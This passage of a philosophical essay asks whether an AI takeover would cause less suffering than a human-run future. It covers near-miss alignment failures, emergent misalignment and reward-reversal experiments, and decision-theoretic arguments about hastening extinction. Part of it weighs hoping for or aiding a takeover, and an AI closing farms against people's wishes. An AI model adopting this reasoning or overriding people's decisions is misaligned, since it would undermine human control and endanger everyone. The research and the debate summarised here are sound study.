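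Humans may be little more likely than a misaligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as they do with farm animals. Many people would also protect wilderness even if building on it could make room for happier minds. According to this argument, people in an aligned future would spend most of their wealth on themselves, and whether their machines were conscious would depend on which machines worked best, as it would for an AI's machines.

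This last point matters to suffering-focused readers too. If efficiency alone decided how workers felt, people and AIs would cause them about equal suffering. Tomasik's figures come close to that, with subroutines and experiments together scoring −100 for the rogue AI and −90 for the human-inspired one. The difference between the futures would then come from what each side created for its own sake, and an AI that valued paperclips would be creating things that don't suffer.

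The argument depends on people being almost as indifferent to their machines as an AI would be. They may be, but people have passed laws against cruelty to animals they had no economic reason to protect, and a few total utilitarians with a small share of the universe could create a huge amount of happiness. In the invented example of 100 units of resources, the happiness from the one unit used for minds built to be happy outweighed the suffering of all the workers. One respondent pointed out that people who kept control could still hand the universe over to AIs later, if it turned out that AIs would use it better. The author replied that this treats human judgment as specially trustworthy, which is the point in dispute.

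The same author still thinks alignment is clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares about existing people or the survival of the human species.

### Cluelessness

None of these calculations can account for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Tomasik included a row for them in his table, but he had no way of knowing whether its value should be −70, −7 or +700.

Such unknowns would not change the comparison if they affected both futures equally. Without them, the totals are −110 for the rogue AI's future and −208.2 for the human one, so if surprises added the same amount to each, the human future would remain 98.2 units worse. The comparison becomes uncertain when there are reasons to think that surprises favour one future and other reasons to think that they favour the other. People might discover much better ways to prevent suffering, since some of them would be looking. They might also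 discover new ways to multiply minds, which many of them would want to do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves called this complex cluelessness. If surprises could be worth anything from −200 to +100 in each future, independently, the human future might be up to 398.2 units worse than the rogue AI's or up to 201.8 units better.

Anthony DiGiovanni has turned this worry into a general argument in a series of essays on what he calls the challenge of unawareness. *Cluelessness*, which summarizes the reasoning, argues that the expected values of our actions are too imprecise to compare, whether with a formal model or informal arguments. It concludes that someone who wants to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times has no justification for preferring any action to any other.

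In the alien calculation, if H is −1, colonizing space from Earth is better when P is above 75 per cent. Someone whose evidence justified a probability of 20 to 30 per cent could conclude that it isn't better. But if nothing in her evidence favoured 30 per cent over 80 per cent, picking a number in between would hide her ignorance, and she should say that she doesn't know which is better. Not knowing which is better is different from judging the two equally good. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, but a slight improvement wouldn't settle a question this uncertain.

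In *On Cluelessness*, a series of posts on people's overall influence over the long-term future, Jim Buhler argues that debates about that future should focus on unawareness. He voted at zero in the March 2026 debate without believing the opposite. He has done some work on preventing bad futures for animals in space, but he also argues that if the far-future effects of our actions outweigh the near ones, we should be deeply uncertain whether those effects help or harm the beings who will live then. That uncertainty lowers the expected value of trying to help them.

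Doubts like these also weaken the usual case for preventing human extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* examines what follows if people know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good on balance. It finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes work on existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities, which save lives worth saving however that future turns out.

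Many effective altruists took the argument seriously. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique (*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*).

One reply is that people have to act anyway. A government must either allow a powerful AI system or forbid it, and a donor must give her money to AI safety, to animal advocates or to nobody. Each choice, including doing nothing, affects the far future. Refusing to estimate the effects leaves the decision to habit or to whoever argues loudest. If someone makes an explicit guess, such as Tomasik's −100, other people can find its mistakes.

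Another reply is that someone might have grounds to expect a better-informed judge to favour human control, even if she couldn't work out the balance of consequences herself. Similarly, a patient may have good reason to take a medicine that competent doctors recommend, without being able to follow their reasoning. But doctors' recommendations have a record of success and failure, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting the future on a galactic scale.

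DiGiovanni's supporters can accept that everyone must choose, but having to choose doesn't show that one option is better. A person lost in fog has to walk in some direction, even with no reason to think it leads home. *Cluelessness* also denies that the argument makes every choice meaningless. The argument removes only the guidance that comes from impartial concern for all consequences, and leaves other values and moral rules in place.

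Some of this ignorance is easier to reduce than the rest. *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* finds the same difficulty in ordinary charity work. A campaign that persuades people to eat less beef may lead them to eat more chickens, which are smaller and so die in greater numbers, or may change how many wild animals live on the land. The essay recommends estimating the main ways a project could backfire, then testing whether plausible changes to the inputs turn a benefit into a harm. Tomasik's comparison fails that test, because changing one entry by less than a fifth reverses it. Someone judging by total suffering alone would have almost no reason to prefer either future, so another reason, such as the wrong of killing everyone now alive, would decide the matter even if given only modest weight.

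## Could an almost aligned AI be worse than either?

Tomasik's two lists compare an AI whose goals come from human values with one whose goals have nothing to do with them. Developers might also build something in between, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that matters. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this a near miss. (In accident prevention the phrase means a disaster that almost happened. Tomasik means a success that almost happened.)

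A paperclip maximizer has no reason to create minds like those of people or animals, except as tools. An AI that had almost learned to care about people and animals might want to fill space with them, and a small error in its goals could then ruin an astronomical number of lives. Tomasik thinks it plausible that many almost aligned AIs would cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer. If so, trying to give an AI human values could make the future worse as judged by those values.

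### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In Tomasik's SignFlip case, engineers have somehow written everything people value into one function that gives better worlds higher scores, and they tell the AI to maximize it. Then a cosmic ray strikes the computer's memory and puts a minus sign in front of the function. The AI now gives its highest score to the world that people would score lowest, so it spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment. The result would be worse the more accurately the engineers had described human values.

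Error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray. Tomasik worries slightly more about human mistakes, and remembers getting physics problems right except for a minus sign. He also recalls the hacking of John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. When an aide asked about a suspicious email, a campaign IT staffer said Podesta should change his password immediately, but typed "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate", which did harm that a gibberish reply would not have done.

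Researchers have made a sign error while training an AI, too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed a language model's reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed a second term, so the model kept writing natural language while making it as negative as possible. The paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Anyone who read the output could see the problem, so testing would probably catch most such errors. An error that arose after an AI had gained power would be much harder to correct.

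In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds slightly abnormal brains, and the creatures might live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because here the suffering is accidental. But the AI would still make as many minds as it could, and its small error would cause suffering that a similar error in making paperclips would not.

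The safest values to give an AI depend on which of these mistakes it makes.

| What the AI is meant to value | If its goal is reversed | If it misunderstands happy minds |
|---|---|---|
| Only happiness | It removes happiness but has no reason to create suffering | It fills space with ill minds |
| Happiness and the absence of suffering | It creates as much suffering as possible | It fills space with ill minds |
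| Only the absence of suffering | It creates as much suffering as possible | It has no wish to create minds |

In SignFlip, where the AI's goals are reversed, a negative utilitarian gains nothing by teaching the AI classical utilitarianism instead of her own view. Both views rank a universe of torment last, so the reversed AI would rank it first. Tomasik notes that she would do better with an AI that cared only about happiness, since reversing its goals would make it minimize happiness rather than maximize suffering.

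### Goals that agree almost everywhere

An AI's goals can match human values in nearly every situation and still lead to the worst outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
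| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but it chooses the one they disagree about. The number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of switches, which makes a single bad entry harder to find.

Cross and colleagues also prove a general result for worlds that can vary continuously. Suppose a test guarantees that the AI's values differ noticeably from human values in only a tiny fraction of situations. However strict the test, some set of values will pass it and still rank the worst possible world highest. Such a set can be constructed by adding a very thin spike to human values at their lowest point. The test will almost never sample the spike, but a sufficiently powerful AI will seek it out.

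The proof shows only that such values exist. Cross and colleagues call their example unnatural, and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their "worst" world is whatever people value least, which might be a dead universe with no suffering.

Another of their models comes closer to MisconfiguredMinds. An AI running a restaurant cares about the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers, as its owners do, but it trades them off differently. It may end up serving as many meals as possible to people who hate them. An AI that cared about both the number of minds and their happiness could make the same mistake.

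### Whether a near miss is worse

Tomasik thinks outcomes like SignFlip could be so terrible that, even if they are very unlikely, they might make near misses the most dangerous category. He does not claim that near misses are worse than other failures on the whole. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the most extreme agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate a creature in unbearable pain if that helped its work. A near-miss AI might also have such a distorted idea of sentience that it created far fewer feeling minds than a fully aligned one.

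Gloor thinks most near misses would involve about as much suffering as an ordinary misaligned AI, but that a few would be exceptionally bad. His category is wider than Tomasik's and includes an AI that faithfully adopts the values of creators who are cruel or who hate a group of people. It also includes an AI whose creators fixed its definition of suffering too early and left out, say, digital minds that resemble insects. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but Gloor expects an AI with human values to create more of them, because people value sentience and activity.

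Philosophers who don't focus on suffering also worry about cruel creators. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI that does what people want will also do what bad people want. They think some techniques could avoid increasing this risk.

### The curve of near-miss risk

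Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a government raises no revenue if it taxes nothing or taxes so heavily that nobody works, and raises the most at some rate in between. He supposes that with no alignment research, AI would end up with goals like a paperclip maximizer's, and the risk of a near miss would be about zero. With perfect research, AI would have exactly the right goals, and the risk would again be zero. Between these extremes the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so more research makes a near miss more likely if we are short of the peak and less likely if we are past it.

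A simple model shows what to look for. Let a be the chance that an AI's goals end up aimed at human values at all, and c the chance that they are then correct. The chance of a near miss is a(1 − c), and research raises both a and c. These are invented figures:

| | Before more research | After more research |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rarely aim AI at human values | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% | 0.25 × 0.45 = 11.25% |
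| Developers nearly always do | 0.90 × 0.50 = 45% | 0.92 × 0.45 = 41.4% |

In both rows, research raises c from 50 to 55 per cent. The risk rises in the first row because research mainly turns complete misses into near ones. It falls in the second because complete misses are already rare, so research mainly corrects near misses.

Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to behave as people want. This suggests that a is already high and that we are to the right of the peak. But the systems may only have learned to act as if they shared human values, and could pursue something quite alien once they had the power to. Studying how they fail could help settle this. If their failures look random, human values probably have little influence on them. If a system fails by doing roughly the opposite of what people want, it has learned what people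 value, and a near miss is a real danger.

The curve shows only how likely a near miss is. Beyond the peak, near misses become rarer but could still become worse, because more accurate values do more damage when reversed.

### How current systems fail

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write flawed computer code also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways, as If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models had learned one narrow bad habit, and it spread to other behavior that people would recognize as evil.

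Researchers have also deliberately reversed some of the preferences of reward models, which score an AI's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two publicly available reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. In a typical pair, the harmful answer tells a parent whose toddler has just had a first seizure that there is usually no need to rush to a doctor.

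Before this training, the models never preferred the harmful answer in any of 799 test pairs. After medical training, one model preferred it in 86 per cent of pairs from the seven fields it hadn't trained on, and after financial training, in 97 per cent. The same model lost only about 5 points on a standard test of reward models, so a developer could easily miss the change.

Puri and Prakash also looked at how the reversal happened. A reward model turns each answer into a direction and scores it by the angle between that direction and a fixed one. Angles below 90 degrees give positive scores. In the model described above, sound answers started at about 78 degrees and harmful ones at about 93. Narrow training of any kind, even training to prefer politer answers, shrank this 15-degree gap to about one degree. Training on harmful answers then moved them just over a degree closer to the fixed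 direction than the sound ones, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

The reversal was incomplete. The altered reward models did worse on the safety questions in the standard test but still usually scored safe answers higher, so they had learned to reward one kind of bad advice rather than harm in general. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model with a reversed reward model, so they don't know whether a language model trained that way would be harmful.

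Other research makes a complete reversal look less likely. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, gave 822 varied prompts to models with emergent misalignment. The less a prompt resembled the harmful training data, the less evil the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Presenting the same training content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut the misalignment by about half on average. They also found no single internal direction for misalignment that all the models shared. When they removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model behaved worse. They conclude that the models were not switching to an evil personality. (Their scores came from another AI model, whose judgments correlated only moderately with those of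 human readers.)

Against this, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models fit harmful training data better by becoming generally misaligned than by learning only the narrow bad habit. Early training doesn't seem to protect them. In the *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) experiments, the mix of early training text affected how well models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow harmful training. Training data that looks harmless can also cause misalignment. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that learned harmless details about someone, such as his favourite soup and composer, inferred that the person was Hitler, and began to identify as him.

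The results make it more plausible that an AI could keep its knowledge of what people value and turn against some of those values. But none of these models tried to create suffering, and the reversals were partial and weaker on inputs unlike the training data. SignFlip requires a complete reversal in a system that is powerful enough to act on it and that nobody can correct.

The same tendency might help developers, because if bad behaviour spreads from one area to another, good behaviour may too. Evans also discusses this possibility. The *If Anyone Builds It* page counts this as good news, though only a minor update.

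Some suffering-focused researchers work on the problem directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says the group now pays more attention to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models, including motives to create suffering outside any conflict. The agenda also says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

### Teaching an AI to care about animals

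Animal advocates hope that developers will teach AI to care about animals, but near misses give them a reason to hesitate. In SignFlip, an AI that had learned to value only people would torment people. If advocates had persuaded everyone to care about insects, the AI would also torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches.

In MisconfiguredMinds, an AI may be able to simulate more animals than people with the same computing power. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion. If the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows in place of one person. Many advocates think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person. Someone who counted a cow as a tenth of a person would count 28 suffering cows as 2.8 suffering people. If she persuaded the AI to fill space with cows instead of people,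 she would, by her own reckoning, make this future almost three times worse. For someone who weighted animals by their neurons, it would make no difference. Tomasik calls the calculation crude, since the computing power needed might depend more on the connections between neurons, or on the brain's mass.

The same applies to concern for digital minds. If people cared only about biological creatures, a faulty AI could create only as many of those as would fit in space. If it also valued minds in computers, it might be able to create far more beings that suffer.

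Tomasik roughly calculates when the danger outweighs the benefit. Suppose the future would contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering if the AI's goal were not reversed. Opposing suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, whereas an AI with a reversed goal would create the maximum. If the chance of such a reversal is greater than one in a million, values that oppose suffering do more harm than good on average. Paperclips don't raise the same problem because the future will probably contain very few of them anyway, so little would be lost if a paperclip maximizer became a paperclip minimizer.

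The calculation has the same weakness as the earlier argument from a small chance of digital suffering, because the one-in-a-million probability is only an example and nobody knows whether a sign flip is more likely than that or a thousand times less likely. It also attributes all the suffering in SignFlip to the people who oppose suffering. Almost everyone hates being tortured, so a reversed AI would have learned about torment even if nobody had ever advocated for animals. Advocates would be responsible only for the suffering that their concern for animals added. For the woman who counts a cow as a tenth of a person, that is still about 64 per cent of the total (1.8 ÷ 2.8).

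Tomasik is undecided about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good overall. He thinks it is "quite positive" among people who can research these questions, and that wider concern helps produce more such people. He is less sure that anyone should try to build concern for suffering into an advanced AI.

Tomasik's examples from human life show that good intentions can backfire. An animal advocate persuades a woman to care deeply about suffering. She notices how much suffering there is in the wild and campaigns to destroy wild habitats, which horrifies the advocate. Some Buddhists release captive animals as an act of mercy, and the practice has become a business in which hunters trap birds to sell for release, then wait to trap them again. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes. He also thinks human instincts keep people from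 going wrong in the very worst ways, and an AI might lack those instincts.

### Staying away from the worst outcomes

Tomasik suggests using error-correcting memory and having independent teams write out the AI's goals separately, so that a mistake by one team would show up when compared with the others' work. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His principle of hyperexistential separation goes further than Tomasik's suggestions by saying that a safe design should be very different from any design that could produce such an outcome.

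He considers giving the AI a decoy goal that makes it treat a harmless object, such as a slip of paper with a certain code on it, as the worst possible thing. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with these slips. He rejects the simple version because the AI could see that the decoy's only effect was to make this outcome possible, and would have reason to delete it.

Yudkowsky's deeper solution is never to give an early AI a full description of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect that its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it with examples, they would label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad". If its goals were then reversed, it would have no way to single out the outcomes worse than death and pursue them. Yudkowsky thinks this is practical because only a small share of possible outcomes are worse than death.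 In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it, but it need not be close to one that would torture everyone.

The principle is hard to apply to language models because they learn what people fear most from human writing. It also conflicts with proposals to give AI a complete set of improved human values, and with some advocates' hope that AI will understand animal suffering in detail.

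### Gloor's verdict on alignment work

Gloor weighs these dangers against the suffering that successful alignment would prevent. An AI that cared about suffering might still use workers or simulations that could feel, but it would accept slightly less efficient methods to spare them. In an essay last updated in 2021, he concludes that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when they make a serious effort to avoid them.

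This example, with invented numbers, shows why that effort matters so much. Suppose that without alignment research, a misaligned AI would cause 100 units of suffering in each of ten futures. The research turns eight of them into aligned futures with 10 units each and two into near misses. It reduces total suffering if the near misses average less than 460 units, which is (1,000 − 80) / 2. If a typical near miss causes 100 units, as Gloor's view suggests, the research reduces suffering by a wide margin. But if a sign flip would cause a million times as much suffering as ordinary misalignment, more than about four sign flips per million near misses would make the research increase suffering. Researchers who made sign flips rarer than that would make the research reduce suffering overall, even if they prevented no other failures.

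Gloor is optimistic partly because he expects the two goals to overlap. An AI that lets people correct it gives them time to notice a flaw, whether the flaw would prevent a utopia or produce a nightmare. He expects that many alignment researchers would anyway prefer methods that keep AI correctable. He wrote before the experiments on emergent misalignment, which let researchers study some of these failures while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

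## What should someone who accepts these arguments do?

A reader who concludes that an AI takeover would probably bring less suffering than a future run by people could hope for a takeover, decline to help prevent one, or try to bring one about. She can't infer from that conclusion which to do unless she also believes that the right act is the one with the best expected results. Even then, she would have to consider what would happen if she tried to bring about a takeover and failed.

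The main suffering-focused writers all oppose trying to prevent a human-controlled future. Tomasik thinks settling space will probably increase suffering, but he advises people who share his values to let others do it in exchange for safeguards. Gloor says downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. Vinding expects any attempt to end civilization to backfire.

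### Tomasik's case for compromise

Tomasik expects others to keep developing AI and space travel whatever he does, and thinks only extreme measures could stop them. Those who continue will end up with most of the world's power, and they will badly want to settle space. Opponents therefore have a tiny chance of stopping them entirely, but a much better chance of persuading them to take precautions.

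Suppose, using invented numbers, that settling space would cause 100 units of suffering. A campaign with a 1 per cent chance of stopping it would prevent 1 unit on average. A bargain that would cut the suffering by a fifth, with an even chance of holding, would prevent 10 on average. The precautions might not burden the settlers much, since few of them want to spread parasites to other planets or run simulations full of pain. A bargain would also limit the harm if suffering reducers are wrong to oppose settlement, and Tomasik sees a roughly 30 per cent chance that settling space would prevent more suffering than it caused.

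Tomasik describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money. Tomasik suggests that such groups could agree to redirect their opposing donations to something they both value.

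People who hold these views will face the same choice many times, which gives them a further reason to cooperate. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the most successful strategies were "nice", meaning they never defected first. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim 0. Over ten rounds against an opponent who begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, always cooperating earns 30 points, while always defecting earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Tomasik adds that suffering reducers should be ready to stop cooperating for a while if the other side makes no concessions.

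Tomasik also worries about the reputation of suffering reducers. Eugenics is more taboo than it would have been without the Nazis, people sometimes associate critics of technology with the Unabomber, and a few violent activists have damaged the cause of animals. If "suffering reducer" became an insult, it might harm the cause of reducing suffering, a concern that nearly everyone shares. Tomasik at first resisted the researcher Carl Shulman's case for cooperation but later decided that Shulman was right.

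### Whether the reasons are only strategic

In the ten-round game, a player who cooperates nine times and then defects in the last round earns 32 points, 2 more than by cooperating throughout, because the opponent has no chance to retaliate. Anyone who succeeded in ending humanity would also make the last move. Tomasik's reasons would therefore not apply to Smart's ruler, whose weapon is certain to work. They apply to real people because real attempts would probably fail, leaving angry survivors and a discredited cause.

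Some researchers offer a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on retaliation. If someone breaks agreements whenever it is safe, and other agents reason much as she does, she has evidence that they will break theirs too. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes this idea in its account of research on cooperation. It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument, since nobody knows how closely one person's decisions match those of the people she bargains with.

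Gloor's reasons are partly principled. He thinks morality includes unconditional care for those who suffer and duties to respect other people's goals and cooperate with them. Most people want humanity to continue, so causing its extinction would violate those duties even if it reduced suffering. He adds, however, that this argument assumes the future will be good enough for people to want it.

His commitment to cooperation extends to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. He doubts that this work reduces suffering, but he accepts it as part of a fair compromise because people with other values care a great deal about it. In return, he thinks the compromise should include work to reduce s-risks.

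For rights theorists such as Regan, the ban on killing people to improve total welfare does not depend on the odds of success or on anyone's reputation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar view, which he calls "niceness" and which includes giving some weight to what others want even if their values are different. He discusses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Fridman is trapped in a computer run by extremely slow-moving aliens who have an equivalent of factory farming. Fridman could escape and change their world, but he and Yudkowsky agree that he wouldn't slaughter all the aliens in the process.

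Carlsmith accepts that preventing severe harm can justify crossing boundaries that people should normally respect, as when the police enter a house to stop child abuse. An AI that cared about animals would be in roughly the same position towards people as Fridman is towards the aliens. By Carlsmith's standard, it might be justified in closing the farms against people's wishes, but it would not be justified in killing everyone who had eaten a chicken.

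Carlsmith also separates the fear that misaligned AI will kill people and take what belongs to them from the fear that it will fill the future with things people find worthless. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding humans who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they leave stamp collectors alone. Someone might therefore strongly oppose a violent AI takeover but not mind if AI systems peacefully came to own much of the universe and used it for paperclips. Carlsmith limits this tolerance in a way that matters to suffering-focused readers. He says that people may not abuse digital minds on their own property any more than they may abuse children there.

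Rights give the reader less guidance on whether she may decline to help. Most rights theorists think that killing is worse than failing to rescue, so she could turn down a job in AI safety without violating anyone's rights. But if she could prevent a massacre with little sacrifice, for example by reporting a dangerous fault, many would say she had a duty to do so, even if she expected the massacre to reduce total suffering.

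### Acting under moral uncertainty

Many people are unsure whether suffering deserves priority. Suppose a donor gives 60 per cent credence to a suffering-focused view on which human control is slightly worse than a takeover, and 40 per cent to an upside-focused view on which human control is extremely valuable. The table shows invented values for what she could do with her money.

| | Suffering-focused view (60%) | Upside-focused view (40%) |
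|---|---|---|
| Fund general work against takeover | −5 | +100 |
| Fund work on the worst AI failures | +20 | +40 |
| Fund neither | 0 | 0 |

If she follows the view she finds more likely, she will fund work on the worst failures. If she instead weights each value by her credence, that work scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28 and general work against takeover scores 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 5 = 37, so she will fund the general work.

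The second method assumes that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other, but nothing guarantees this, as Ord's objection about units suggests. She could instead rescale the views so that the distance between the best and worst options is the same on both, which here means multiplying the suffering-focused column by 4. General work then scores 40 − 12 = 28 and work on the worst failures scores 48 + 16 = 64, so her choice changes back. Gloor refers to variance voting, MacAskill's more refined version, which gives each view the same variance across the options.

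If nobody were working on the worst failures, she could fund only general work or nothing, and the methods would give different answers. She would fund nothing if she followed the likelier view, but she would fund general work if she added up the raw values. After rescaling, general work would be worth −100 on the likelier view and +100 on the other. Weighted by her credences, these sum to 40 − 60 = −20, so she would fund nothing.

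Gloor also mentions an imagined moral parliament, in which each view gets seats in proportion to the donor's credence in it. The suffering-focused majority could vote to spend everything on the worst failures. Moving half the money to general work would lower the outcome by 12.5 points on the majority's scale and raise it by 30 on the minority's, so the minority would have good reason to offer a concession on some other question in exchange.

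The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that moral uncertainty favours reducing s-risks, because most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what makes a future good. That is a reason to choose work that does reasonably well on every view, even if some views rank other work higher. But an upside-focused person may think the worst futures are so unlikely that preventing extinction is far more valuable. If she assigns a large enough value to preventing extinction, adding up expected value across moral views will always favour her choice.

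### Option value

Some effective altruists think that even a small credence in an upside-focused view, perhaps 1 to 20 per cent, makes preventing extinction the top priority. Their reason is option value, meaning that survival would give wiser descendants the chance to decide whether suffering has priority.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered this option value small because people wise enough to use the option would mostly avoid bad futures anyway. Gloor agrees, and expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people gain control.

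The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways humanity could survive for a long time and still lose the option. Settlers might spread through space before reflecting enough, and then be too far apart to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from people.

Because of the second possibility, option value is a stronger reason to prevent a takeover than to prevent most pandemics. The survivors of a pandemic could rebuild and think again, whereas an AI that kept its original goals would have no reason to ask whether people had been wrong about suffering. Gloor's objection still limits the argument, since preventing a takeover preserves the option only if people who would use it well remain in charge.

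Gloor thinks there is some option value in letting humanity survive and decide later what to do. Some danger would remain even after long reflection, and wise descendants could reduce it. They might also discover that suffering elsewhere in the universe matters more than people now realize. Tomasik thinks there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would see suffering in ordinary physical processes throughout much of reality. If people could redesign those processes without giving up much happiness, he expects most would agree to do it. Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not the top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views.

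### Pettigrew's argument from risk

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew presents the argument that caution about risk can favour hastening extinction. He imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve the future, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

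Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of human life at the highest level of pleasure. The worst future is as bad as the best is good, but a hundred times less likely. The last column of the table gives approximate weights for a cautious person, calculated from his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and extremely happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
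| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

According to standard decision theory, people should multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results. The happy future then contributes 10<sup>14</sup> and the miserable one −10<sup>12</sup>, so humanity's survival is well worth protecting. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that people may rationally be more cautious, and her theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

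In Buchak's theory, a function R represents a person's attitude to risk. The weight of an outcome is R(the probability of doing at least that well) − R(the probability of doing better). Pettigrew uses R(x) = x<sup>1.5</sup>. The best future has a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>, so its weight is (10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>1.5</sup>, more than 300 times smaller than its probability. The worst future has a probability of 10<sup>−7</sup>, so its weight is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1.5</sup>, about 1.5 times its probability.

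The happy future now contributes about 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> and the miserable one −1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Even with the mediocre future included, the total is clearly negative, while extinction has a value close to zero. A donor this cautious should choose the Quiet End Foundation.

This degree of caution sounds ordinary in an everyday example. Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher who must choose between seeing a guaranteed number of new species and taking a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100. With R(x) = x<sup>1.5</sup>, she would find the gamble about as good as seeing 35 species for certain. A slightly bolder birdwatcher, who valued it at about 41 species, would have an exponent of 1.3. With the other figures unchanged, she should support the Happy Future Fund, so a small difference in attitude to risk can reverse the recommendation.

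Pettigrew doesn't think that counting animals and artificial minds would reverse the verdict against humanity. Counting them would add happiness to the best future and misery to the worst, and if it raised every value in proportion, the ranking would stay the same. Great art and science might make a difference, since they would add value to the happy future without making the miserable one worse. At an exponent of 1.5, they would have to make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable to reverse the verdict.

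A second argument extends the conclusion to people who enjoy risk. Pettigrew imagines a climber leading eight people who are roped together. They reach a dangerous stretch, and she can't consult them, but she knows that five would want to go on and three to turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, so a donor acting on their behalf might have to support the Quiet End Foundation whatever her own attitude to risk.

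Pettigrew does not recommend that anyone do this. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw and hopes only that readers will think harder about risk.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue instead that the climber should turn back because she may not expose people to a serious danger they haven't accepted. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

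They also doubt that anyone can defer to the attitudes of future people, because present choices affect who those people will be. In one of their examples, a parent can have a child now, who would face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude would favour the certain life and the risk-loving child's would favour the gamble, so judged by the attitude of whichever child she has, she should have chosen differently.

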